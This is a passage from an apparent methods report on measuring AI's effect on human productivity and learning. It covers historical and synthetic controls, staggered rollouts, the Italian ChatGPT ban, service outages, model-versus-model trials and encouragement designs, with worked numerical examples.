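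When they are only roughly alike, the old results can count for less. A common method is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For completion rates, this amounts to multiplying the old counts by *a*:

control rate = (new successes + *a* × old successes) ÷ (new people + *a* × old people)

At a weight of 0.25, the 76 old controls add as much information as 19 new ones, and their 5 successes count as 1.25. If 3 of 25 new controls succeed, the combined success rate is 4.25 ÷ 44, or 9.7%.

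| Weight | Old controls count as | Control rate | Uplift in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 people | 12.0% | 7.5 | ±15.5 |
| 0.25 | 19 people | 9.7% | 9.8 | ±12.4 |
| 1 | 76 people | 7.9% | 11.6 | ±10.3 |

The margins assume that the true rate without AI has not changed since the old controls were tested. If it has risen by 5 points, giving the old controls a weight of 0.25 makes the estimated uplift about 2.2 points too high on average, because they count as 19 of the 44 people in the control group. Counting them in full makes it 3.8 points too high.

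Some bias can still be worth accepting. The next table gives the typical error in the control rate, in percentage points, from bias and chance combined.

| Weight | No drift | Rise of 5 points | Rise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 8.0 |

With only 25 new controls, giving the old data a weight of 0.25 produces less error than ignoring it, even after a 10-point rise. Giving it full weight after such a rise produces more error than ignoring it. The remaining error is harder to see, though, because the usual margin of error leaves out the bias.

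### Choosing the weight

Researchers can fix the weight in advance. If they expect the true rate to have moved by about *d* in either direction, and the old rate has a standard error of *s*, a reasonable weight is

*a* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *d*²)

The old figure of 6.6% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If a researcher expects a drift of 5 points, the weight is 0.24, close to the 0.25 in the example. The formula also limits how much old data can contribute, because a larger old sample doesn't reduce drift. Even 760 old controls, instead of 76, would count as only 24 people.

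The expected drift is a judgement, so experts may disagree about it. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, suggests that a formal survey of experts may help. It asks researchers to justify their choice of weight in the protocol and to repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. In the example, the uplift ranges from 7.5 points at a weight of 0 to 11.6 at a weight of 1, and is statistically significant only at weights above about 0.6.

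Other methods calculate the weight from the data, so that old controls count for less when their results differ from those of the new ones. The FDA notes that this gives some protection against conflicting data but requires more decisions, such as how quickly the weight should fall. Harton and colleagues instead weight each old control separately, giving more weight to people whose recorded characteristics resemble those of the new participants. That would help if the old group had too many biology students, for example, but it can't correct for a change that affected everyone alike.

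### When old and new controls disagree

Suppose 7 of the 25 new controls finish (28%) instead of 3. In the randomized comparison, AI now appears to lower completion by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 20. Counting the old controls in full would turn this into a gain of 7.6 points. The researchers should probably drop the old data and find out what changed, but that leaves only 25 controls, which is too few. A trial that borrows old controls needs a plan for recruiting more new ones if this happens.

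Smaller differences between the old and new controls are harder to detect. A rate of 12% among 25 new controls is compatible with no drift, but also with a rise of well over 10 percentage points. Recruiting more new controls has limited benefit because the old rate of 6.6% is uncertain by more than 5 points. Even with unlimited new controls, a study would detect a 5-point rise less than half the time.

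A small study can easily miss an important difference between historical and new controls, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the groups can be combined. Testing for carryover in a crossover trial has the same weakness. The design in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* instead uses an equivalence test, which allows pooling only if there is good evidence that the groups are similar. This is safer, but 25 new controls would almost never provide such evidence.

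In Pan's simulations of a trial with 50 treated patients and 25 new controls, automatic weighting did not eliminate the errors caused by using old data. In one scenario with strong drift, a useless treatment appeared effective 10% of the time, even though the method had reduced the weight of the old data. The design was supposed to limit this to 2.5%. In another scenario, the old study had misclassified some outcomes. With full pooling, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 60.8% of the time. Automatic weighting raised this to 91.8% but left a bias of 4.8 percentage points.

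The method also gave the misclassified data about the same weight as sound data with the same success rate. Agreement between results is therefore a poor substitute for checking how the old study was done. An old group with stricter graders and easier tasks might match the new controls exactly because the two differences happen to cancel out.

Old results can be useful even when nobody combines them with new ones. Peto and Pike recommended using them to question surprising results. If a new trial finds a large uplift mainly because its control group did much worse than earlier groups, the result may be a fluke. In AI research, the new controls may instead have lost skill through using AI. If people scored 60 on the memo task in 2021 and regular users score 52 without AI today, the 8-point difference estimates the lasting effect of AI exposure plus the effect of anything else that has changed.

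### Predicted and simulated controls

Some researchers try to predict how each participant would have done without the treatment. They fit a statistical model to old control data, then enter a new participant's age, education and test scores. The prediction is often called a digital twin, although usage varies. EMA plans to define the term in a forthcoming paper.

A digital twin can replace a control group or assist one. Suppose a writer scores 75 with the new assistant and would score 52 today without it, but a model based on memos from 2021 predicts 60. If that prediction replaces the control group, the estimated uplift is 15 instead of the true 23. A historical control group would give the same estimate, and the twin shares its weaknesses because a model fitted to data from 2021 contains no information about what changed later.

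In a randomized trial, researchers can make predictions for both groups and compare how far each group's scores differ from them:

(75 − 60) − (52 − 60) = 15 + 8 = 23

The prediction is 8 points too high for both groups, so the error cancels out, and the trial still measures the effect of taking AI away from regular users. A good prediction makes the result more precise. If predicted and actual scores have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the estimate falls by 0.6², or 36%, and a trial of 110 people becomes about as precise as one of 172. This is a much safer way to use the model because, if it is out of date and predicts poorly, the trial loses most of that gain but the comparison remains fair.

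Researchers can also use language models to simulate participants. For example, a researcher might describe a 20-year-old economics student without laboratory experience and have the model predict what she would do. This is cheap, but it is a weak basis for a control group. The model is trained on what people wrote, which includes few records of novices failing at a laboratory bench. Its training also covers much more than the student has learned, so it has to predict which mistakes she would make. If the training text runs past 2022, some of it describes people who already had AI.

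Experts can't reliably make such guesses either. The Active Site researchers planned for 18.8% of their control group to finish, and 6.6% did. A model trained on experts' writing could easily overestimate in the same way. Adding more simulated participants would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the bias. With 10,000 simulated participants, the margin of error around a simulated rate of 6.6% would be half a percentage point, even if the true rate were 15%.

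The only convincing check would be to compare the simulation with real people who did the same kind of task without AI. Researchers who can find such people can use them as controls, and without them nobody knows how wrong the simulation is. Simulated participants may still be useful for finding unclear instructions before a trial begins.

### What to record now

Researchers in 2030 will use today's results as historical controls, and by then people who can work without AI may be even harder to find. Many of the problems above arise because earlier researchers kept too little from their studies, and most of what is missing would have cost little to store.

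| What to keep | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Participants' actual work, with times and drafts | Grading old and new work together, or scoring it in a new way |
| Full instructions, materials and versions of permitted software | Repeating the same control condition |
| Copies of the search results and web pages participants saw | Checking how much AI content reached them |
| The scoring guide and examples of graded work | Detecting changes in grading standards |
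| Each person's education, test scores and history of AI use | Matching or weighting individuals |
| Pay, recruitment messages, refusals and dropouts | Judging whether similar people took part |
| Some tasks that nobody publishes | Testing for leaked answers |

Researchers should keep these records for each participant, because averages don't allow matching or reweighting. They also need participants' permission for later researchers to use the data. At least one of the recorded test scores should predict performance on the task. Among the Active Site control participants, for instance, those who did better on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to grow cells successfully.

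Repeating the same control condition at regular intervals would be better still, because it measures drift directly. The researcher who wrote METR's account of the trial proposes running such trials twice a year, or even continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. Each round could include a small group without AI. If that group had 25 people every six months, researchers could compare the first 75 with the last 75 after three years. The smallest change they could reliably detect would be about 13 percentage points for a task that about 9% of people finish, and about 5 points for a memo graded out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A team that starts such a series should therefore include at least one task with a finely graded score and use exactly the same version every time.

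## Using rollouts, bans and outages

Rollouts, bans and outages change some people's access to AI while other people's access stays the same, so researchers can compare the two groups over the same months. Comparing today's participants with people tested in 2021 mixes the effect of AI with everything else that has changed since, and a same-period comparison can avoid this. Researchers also don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. But they don't choose who gains or loses access, so they have to estimate how those people would have done if their access hadn't changed.

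### Comparing changes instead of levels

The Michigan grades study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change instead of where they end up. Suppose one office of a firm gets an AI assistant in March and another office doesn't. These are their average memo scores:

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the assistant | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Office without it | 56 | 61 | +5 |

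The estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. Using the 11-point gap in April would overstate the effect, because 4 of those points were there before the first office got the assistant. Using the first office's 12-point rise would also overstate it, because something else, perhaps a training course, raised scores in both offices.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first office would also have gained 5 points without the assistant. The offices don't have to start at the same level. But if the firm gave the assistant to an office that had just hired several good writers, that office might have gained 8 points anyway, in which case the assistant added only 4.

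Researchers can't observe what the first office would have done otherwise, so they usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier months. A clear divergence is a good reason to abandon the comparison. Finding no divergence is weaker evidence that the comparison is sound, because noisy data can hide one and the groups may diverge later for reasons unrelated to AI.

Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. Suppose a control team goes from 2 to 3 solved problems an hour while a team given AI goes from 4 to 7. If both teams would have gained the same number without AI, the AI team would have reached 5, so the effect is 2 problems an hour. If both would have gained the same percentage, it would have reached 6, so the effect is 1. The choice of scale matters most when the groups start far apart.

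Announcing a rollout in advance can also distort the comparison. Suppose a team writes ten memos a week and the assistant will let it write eleven. If people put off two memos until the assistant arrives, the team writes eight in the last week without it and thirteen in the first week with it, so the assistant appears to add five memos a week instead of one. Researchers can reduce this error by leaving out the weeks around the start date.

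### When groups adopt at different times

Firms often introduce software one team at a time, so teams still waiting can serve as controls for those that have started. In this example, every team would score 60 every quarter without AI, and the assistant adds 4 points in a team's first quarter of use, 8 in its second and 12 in its third.

| Team | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
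| North, starts in quarter 2 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| East, starts in quarter 3 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| South, starts in quarter 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 64 |

When East starts, its score rises by 4 points while South's stays the same, so comparing the two gives the correct effect of 4. North would be a bad control because its staff are still getting better at using the assistant. Its score also rises by 4 points that quarter, so comparing East with North would give an effect of zero.

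A common way to analyse such data is a regression with one term for each team, one for each quarter and one for having AI. It uses both kinds of comparison. For this table, its estimate of the effect is 2 points, which is smaller than any of the actual effects and below their average of 6.7. Newer methods avoid the problem by using as controls only teams that haven't started using AI yet or never do.

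No method can help once South has started, because every team then has the assistant. In the fourth quarter, the assistant has raised North's score by 12 points, but that effect can't be measured. This rollout can therefore measure the effect of at most two quarters of use.

Individuals also start using AI at different times. Browsing records can show when each person first opened a chatbot, and later adopters can serve as controls until they start. The weakness is that people choose when to start. Someone who first uses a chatbot in the week she begins a university course will read and write more that month with or without the chatbot. Her earlier records may look just like those of later adopters, so comparing them may not reveal the problem.

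### The customer-support rollout

The best-known study of this kind uses data from before ChatGPT existed. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Their firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents still waiting for the assistant almost certainly had no other chatbot to use, and a comparison group like that would be hard to arrange now.

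Two people ran all the training sessions, which determined how quickly the tool was rolled out. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. The share of a typical team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The firm had also capped its budget for the tool, so many agents never got it and could serve as controls throughout the study.

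The estimated effect shrank as Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the comparison fairer:

| Comparison | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with AI and agents who never got it | 0.8 |
| Agents with AI and the same group before | 0.5 |
| Adjusting for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also adjusting for each agent's usual performance and experience | 0.30 |

The last figure is a 15% increase on the earlier average of 1.97, and the version published in 2025 reports the same percentage. Most of the 0.8 difference therefore had other causes. Agents who later got the tool already solved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it, and many were still learning the job.

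Managers chose who got access first, and they may have chosen people who were about to improve. To check this, the researchers predicted each agent's start date from the date the first colleague in the same team got access, which depends much less on that agent's own prospects. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55. The managers' choices therefore don't seem to have inflated the result, but the gap between the two estimates leaves the size of the effect fairly uncertain. Effects that grow over time were not much of a problem, because the gain appeared in the first month, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level. Several of the newer methods gave similar results.

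The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how agents managed without it. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. Compared with before they had the assistant, agents finished chats 10% to 15% faster when it was working and 15% to 25% faster during major outages.

Agents seem to have learned from the assistant's suggestions, so comparing only outage hours with normal hours would make it seem that the assistant was useless or even slowed people down. During outages, agents showed little improvement one month after they started using it but a clear improvement after three months, and the gains were concentrated among those who had followed its advice closely. The estimates are noisy, and customers may have had different problems during outages. The assistant could also keep working for agents who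 had logged in before the crash, so the people who lost it were not a random selection.

### Alibaba's one-month control group

A firm can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who gets the tool first. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba did this on its shopping platform Taobao. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen customer-service agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, while another 3,045 agents worked without it. All of the agents had been in the job for less than a year.

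Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a problem by 8.2% and total chat time by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change noticeably.

These are intention-to-treat effects, and agents used the assistant in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for compliers, using it in every chat rather than in none cuts the time to identify a problem by 32% and raises ratings by 0.184 points. Both effects are about four times as large as the effects of access.

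On 20 February, the day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone. Agents had been using it more each week, so its effect might have kept growing, but there was no longer a control group for measuring that growth. Comparing the two original groups in March would have shown only the effect of four extra weeks of practice.

The effect measured in a rollout can also depend on who gets access first. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 among the fifth with the highest, perhaps because the assistant disrupted how those agents handled several chats at once. If Alibaba had started with its highest-rated agents and measured the effect only until everyone else got access, it would have concluded that the assistant lowers ratings.

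Firms could solve much of this at little cost by giving staff access in random order and having a small group wait longer. If a firm with 1,000 staff gives an assistant to 950 of them and has 50 randomly chosen people wait, the comparison is about as precise as a trial with 95 people in each group, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The firm would still have to keep the waiting group from using other AI.

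### Building a synthetic control

When a ban or a new tool affects a whole country or firm at once, there may be no single good comparison. Researchers can instead use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several untreated units, called donors. They choose the weights so that the average closely follows the treated unit before the event, then use the average's later path to estimate what would have happened without the event.

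Suppose one region gets an AI tool after its second year of data and two other regions don't. The figures are an index of output.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Donor B | 110 | 116 | 122 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 100 | 104 | 108 |
| Region with the tool | 100 | 104 | 114 |

The weights normally have to be zero or more and add up to one. If Donor A has weight *w*, matching the first year requires

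90*w* + 110(1 − *w*) = 100

which gives *w* = 0.5. Equal weights also reproduce the second year, since (92 + 116) ÷ 2 = 104. In the third year the mix reaches 108 and the treated region 114, so the estimated effect is 6.

Neither donor would have been a good control alone. The treated region gained 10 points in the third year, while Donor A gained 2 and Donor B gained 6. Difference-in-differences would have estimated the effect as 8 points with Donor A and 4 with Donor B. The mix is a better control here because it grew at the same rate as the treated region before the tool arrived.

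Two years of data are far too few for a real study. With many donors and a short history, some set of weights will nearly always fit by chance, so a good fit is little guide to the future. Sometimes no weights fit. For example, no mix of these two donors could match a region that started at 120, because both started lower.

Placebo tests show how unusual the result is. Researchers pretend that each donor in turn got the tool, build a synthetic version of it from the other donors, and measure how much the two differ after the event. If gaps of 6 points are common among regions where nothing happened, the original 6-point gap is weak evidence of an effect. The treated region would have the largest gap by chance one time in 20 with 19 donors, but one time in three with only two, so a test with two donors could never be convincing. Researchers can also pretend the event happened at an earlier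 date, when the gap should stay near zero.

None of these checks reveals whether the donors were using AI themselves. Suppose people in both donor regions began using chatbots in the third year and this raised their average by 4 points. Without AI the mix would have reached only 104, so the true effect is 114 − 104 = 10 instead of 6. In general:

estimated effect = true effect − the donors' average gain from AI since the matching period

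Steady AI use among the donors matters less, because it affects their figures both before and after the event. In 2026, though, AI use is still rising and the models are still improving, so the donors' gain from AI probably grows every year. The estimate then measures what the tool added beyond the AI that people elsewhere were adopting anyway.

Places without ChatGPT may still have other AI. ChatGPT isn't available in China, for example, but Alibaba built an assistant for its agents on its own Qwen models.

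### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted four weeks, until 28 April. It came suddenly, so people had little time to prepare, and developers in neighbouring countries kept their access. GitHub, where developers store and share code, records the time of each public change, so researchers could use it to measure the block's effect on programmers.

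Three analyses of the same ban came to different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the ban was still in force. A year later they replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more developers and used different measures of output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period.

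| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | first two working days of the ban and the same days a week earlier | four working days before and after | eight weeks before, four during, four after |
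| Overall result | about 50% fewer software releases among developers who listed an organisation | no significant change in output | output down 6.4% |
| By experience | significant fall only for accounts opened before 2016 | less experienced developers did more | newest quarter of developers down 15.2%, others not significantly changed |

The 50% fall was small in absolute terms. On a normal day only 2.4% of these developers released a new version of their software, and that share dropped by 1.2 percentage points during the first two days of the ban. Their other activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and releases recovered within days, so developers may simply have released their software two days late.

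Two studies found opposite results for less experienced developers. In their 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these developers were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days of the ban, and that project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or had been distracting them. Bonabi and colleagues, however, found that beginners lost the most output and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

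Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimates show the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two papers also define inexperience differently, with one using accounts opened since 2017, about half of the total, and the other using the newest quarter of accounts. It isn't clear how much of the disagreement this explains.

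The 6.4% estimate also depends on the starting point. Bonabi and colleagues compared the ban with the eight weeks before it and found no significant difference in trends during those weeks. But Italian output, relative to the other countries, was 6% to 7% higher in the first two of those weeks than in the last, which could account for much of the result. Averaging their weekly estimates gives a fall of about 4% compared with the last four weeks before the ban, and about 9% compared with the first four. Output did return to its earlier level when ChatGPT came back, which is better evidence that the ban had some effect.

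Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%, but this result is harder to accept. Sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, and it rose above its old level only after the ban ended, most clearly in the third week. They suggest that developers used the time they saved to help others, but something else in Italy that week could have caused the rise.

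The sample sizes also make the results look more certain than they are. All three analyses calculate their margins of error as if each developer were independent evidence. But the ban affected only one country, and a local deadline or good weather could affect thousands of Italian developers together. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this in 2024 by pretending that the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022, and found almost no effect. These checks are useful, but two weeks are too few to show how often Italian output changes by a few per cent for no obvious reason.

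### Getting round a ban

Italians could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. To estimate how many tried, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a form of synthetic control in their first paper, predicting from other EU countries how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. Searches were 52 points above this prediction on the ban's first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week, on Google's relative scale. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

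People who got round the ban make its effect look smaller, in the same way as contamination in a trial. Suppose 30% of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT for their code and a third of them found a way back in. Only 20% of developers then lost access. If average output fell by 6.4%, theirs must have fallen by

6.4% ÷ 0.20 = 32%

That would be a very large effect for a four-month-old chatbot, which is another reason to suspect that something else caused part of the 6.4%.

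Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs mattered little, because their results were similar in the first week alone, before many people could have started using one. But the searches peaked on the first working day, so the first week may have been when people were busiest getting round the ban and lost the most time doing so. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally blamed the fall in releases on developers setting up workarounds instead of writing code. If that explanation is right, results from the first days measure the inconvenience of a ban and are weak evidence of how useful ChatGPT was.

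People can also get round a ban by using rival models. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Italians could still use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. But Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, so Italians probably needed a VPN for those as well. GitHub Copilot remained available throughout the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. They take the similarity of these figures as evidence against switching. But output fell less in the languages where switching would have helped more, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule switching out.

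These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, a developer who lost ChatGPT had few alternatives. If a country blocked one chatbot today, most of its users would switch to another within minutes, so a study of the ban would measure the difference between two assistants.

### What outages measure

Outages are usually even more sudden than bans, and users can't anticipate them. Because outages are short and frequent, researchers can also compare people's behavior during an outage with the same people's behavior on nearby days. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by the finance researcher He, uses 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. The controls for each stock are the same stock at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. This removes both lasting differences between stocks and the usual daily pattern, such as heavy trading just after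 the market opens.

Anything unusual about the day of an outage can still distort the estimate. If big news sends millions of people to ChatGPT and overloads it, the news will also affect trading. Thousands of stocks may provide millions of observations, but they all share the same 21 outages, which limits precision.

Other finance research has found that stock trading falls during ChatGPT outages, particularly for companies that have just released news. Even an hour's delay can matter in trading, but most work is less urgent. An analyst whose assistant fails for two hours can answer her emails first and write her memos later, much as participants in the South Korean study postponed work until they could use chatbots again. Measuring output over the whole day or week allows for this, but it makes the effect of a short outage much harder to detect.

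An outage is also too short for people to adapt to working without AI, and they may still be using output they got before it began. The measured effect can therefore be much larger or smaller than the effect of working without AI for a long time.

### Two more recent opportunities

Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 because of a US government order, and restored them on 1 July. The order targeted users of certain nationalities but cut off everyone, according to Tech Times' *Claude Accuracy Degradation After Fable Ban Has a Name* (2026). If Americans had kept their access, they could have served as a control group, but every country was affected.

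Researchers could instead compare people who had used the withdrawn models heavily with people who relied on other companies' models. But Anthropic had released one of the two, Fable 5, only three days before the order, so its heavy users were enthusiasts who had barely learned to work with it. These users could also go back to the assistant they had used the week before. In the memo example, their scores would fall from 75 points to 70, whereas a regular user without any AI would score 52. Self-reports would also be unreliable. Tech Times describes complaints that Claude had become less accurate after the withdrawal, but people who had just tried a better model may have judged the older ones more harshly.

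The spread of AI answers in Google's search results is more promising because they reached different places at different times. Aral and colleagues found these answers in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, when France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba still had none. In Iceland they appeared on only 7.4% of searches, while Switzerland went from none to more than 55%.

A researcher could compare French-speaking Swiss students with students just across the border in France, before and after AI answers in search reached Switzerland. The two groups share a language and can read the same web pages. The researcher would need test results from before the change and its exact date, which two rounds of searches a year apart can't provide. The students in France would also have had ChatGPT all along, so the comparison could show only what AI answers in search add for people who already have chatbots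 (perhaps the 3 points between plain search and search with summaries in the memo example), not how either group would do without AI.

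## Comparing AI with AI when no AI-free group exists

Many studies, like the comparison of Swiss and French students, can now measure only what one kind of AI adds for people who already have another, because researchers can't find or maintain a group without AI. Researchers can still, for example, give a randomly chosen half of the participants a newer model or an extra tool on top of the AI they already use, or encourage that half to use AI more. These trials are easier to run, but they don't directly measure the effect of having AI compared with having none.

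### A new model against an old one

In the memo example, a regular user scores 70 with last year's assistant and 75 with the new one. A trial that randomly assigns regular users to one or the other measures this 5-point difference, with last year's assistant as the active comparator. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have less reason to refuse or cheat.

Researchers can also hide which group a participant is in more easily when both groups use AI, because two chatbots are hard to tell apart compared with a chatbot and no chatbot. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that hiding the assignment is often infeasible in AI trials, because participants know whether they are using an AI and their expectations may affect how they perform. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, randomly assigned students to different AI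 tutors without telling them which model they had. The study added new tutors as they became available. In a study like this, a fair comparison of an early tutor with a late one uses only students who enrolled while both were on offer, because later students may differ from earlier ones.

The drawback is that a smaller difference takes more people to detect. A 5-point difference takes about 63 people per group, the same as for the 5-point recovery in the abstinence example. The 15-point difference between the new assistant and never having had AI would take fewer than ten per group.

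Both models also have to stay the same throughout the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests after their team started designing its experiment, and they could no longer get the earlier version. Kelly and colleagues advise keeping the model version fixed for this reason. A model that anyone can download is a more durable comparator because researchers can keep a copy that no company can change.

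### When both models do equally well

If a trial finds no difference between two models, they may both help or both be useless. The trial can't distinguish these cases because it has no group without AI:

| | No AI (not in the trial) | Old model | New model | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models help | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Neither model helps | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In drug research, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Approved antidepressants, for example, often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials, partly because many patients improve on the placebo. If a new antidepressant matches an old one in a trial without a placebo group, the new drug may still be ineffective, because the old one might not have beaten a placebo in that trial. Drug companies therefore often test a new drug against both the old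 drug and a placebo.

An AI trial can lack assay sensitivity because the task is too hard, as in the Active Site laboratory trial, where only about 6% of participants finished. The task can also be so easy that everyone gets full marks, or participants may barely use the models. These faults make the two groups' results more alike. A developer hoping to show that its new model is better has good reason to avoid them, but one hoping to show that its new model is no more dangerous than existing ones has less reason to, because a badly run trial would support its case.

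Researchers who want to show that two models are equivalent need an equivalence test, as they do before pooling old and new controls. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *StudentBench*, which also compared AI tutors with human ones, set the limit at 0.25 standard deviations of learning gains in either direction. A difference of 0.05 with an interval from −0.10 to 0.20 would pass, but the same difference with an interval from −0.20 to 0.30 would fail because the interval extends beyond 0.25.

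The limit also has to be smaller than the benefit of the older treatment. If human tutoring raised learning by only 0.20 standard deviations, an AI tutor that taught nothing would still be within 0.25 of it. *StudentBench* could check for this because it included a group without tutoring. A trial without such a group has to take the older treatment's benefit from earlier research.

### Adding up a chain of trials

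Relying on earlier research means assuming that the old treatment still works as well as it did when researchers compared it with no treatment. Drug researchers call this the constancy assumption. An antibiotic that cured most infections in 1970 may do much less against today's resistant bacteria, so a new drug that only matches it may not be much use.

Suppose a first AI model beat no AI by 8 points, a second model beat the first by 5, and a third beat the second by 4. Adding these up suggests that the third model beats no AI by 17 points, because the scores for the first and second models cancel out:

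(first − none) + (second − first) + (third − second) = third − none

But they cancel out only if people score the same with a given model in both of the trials that include it. Suppose the trials took place a year apart and participants got better at using AI in the meantime:

| Trial | Older condition | Newer condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | No AI: 60 | First model: 68 | 8 |
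| Year 2 | First model: 72 | Second model: 77 | 5 |
| Year 3 | Second model: 79 | Third model: 83 | 4 |

Scores with the first model rose by 4 points between the first two trials, and scores with the second rose by 2 between the last two. If people who have never used AI still score 60, the third model's advantage over no AI is 83 − 60 = 23 points. The chain leaves out the 6 points (4 + 2) that came from practice.

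A chain can also overstate the effect. Suppose scores with each model had stayed the same, but AI answers in search had raised the score without an assistant from 60 to 63. The first model would now add 5 points instead of 8, and the total effect would be 14 points, not the 17 the chain gives. Researchers may also choose harder tasks as models improve, and 4 points on a hard memo can't simply be added to 8 points on an easy one.

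Random errors accumulate even if nothing has changed. If each of the three trials has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin for the sum is

√(4² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 7 points

so the total could be anywhere from about 10 to 24. A single trial of the third model against no AI, with as many people as one of these trials, would have a margin of 4. To match that, each trial in the chain would need three times as many people, or nine times as many in total.

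Bias can accumulate faster than random error. In a chain of nine trials, the margin of error is three times as large as in one trial, but a bias of 1 point in the same direction each time adds up to 9 points. Such a bias is likely if companies publish comparisons mainly when their new model wins.

Researchers can test part of the chain by giving the first model to another group in the latest trial and checking whether the second model still beats it by 5 points. However, the change from the earlier result would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so they would detect only a large change. To test the first link, between the first model and no AI, they would still need to find people who can work without AI.

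### Encouraging people to use AI more

In an encouragement design, everyone may use AI as they like, but researchers randomly choose some people to receive reminders, training or a free subscription. Suppose students who get no reminders use AI for 7 hours over a term, while those who get them use it for 12 hours and score 0.10 standard deviations higher in the exam. The effect of an extra hour is

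0.10 ÷ (12 − 7) = 0.02 standard deviations.

This is the complier effect again, with hours of use in place of the share of people who use AI. It applies only to students who respond to the reminders. If half of the students add 10 hours and the other half add none, the result doesn't measure how much the second half would gain from more use.

The calculation again assumes that assignment affects scores only through hours of AI use. Reminders that also prompt students to start revising earlier would break this assumption, and so would training that teaches students to use AI better. If a workshop raised scores by improving how students use AI but left their hours unchanged, the formula would divide by zero.

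A trial registered as *AI Tutor in the Business Economics Classroom* varies the strength of the encouragement. Between 26 March and 2 May 2026, some students receive a single email about an AI tutor and others receive weekly emails. The planned outcomes include tutor use, quiz scores and final grades. With several levels of encouragement, researchers can test whether an extra hour with the tutor helps light users as much as heavy ones, provided that the emails change behaviour enough. Detecting an effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations would also require nearly 1,600 students per group.

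It's tempting to multiply 12 hours by 0.02 and conclude that AI adds 0.24 standard deviations compared with not using it at all. But the trial measured only the change from 7 hours to 12. The first few hours might help most, because students ask about whatever confuses them most, or they might do harm by replacing practice. Both of these patterns would produce the same trial result:

| Hours of AI use | Score if the first hours help most | Score if the first hours do harm |
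|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Gain from 7 to 12 hours | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The full effect of 12 hours is 0.45 standard deviations in one case and 0.05 in the other. Even students who didn't use AI that term would probably have been exposed to it before, so their scores wouldn't be the missing baseline.

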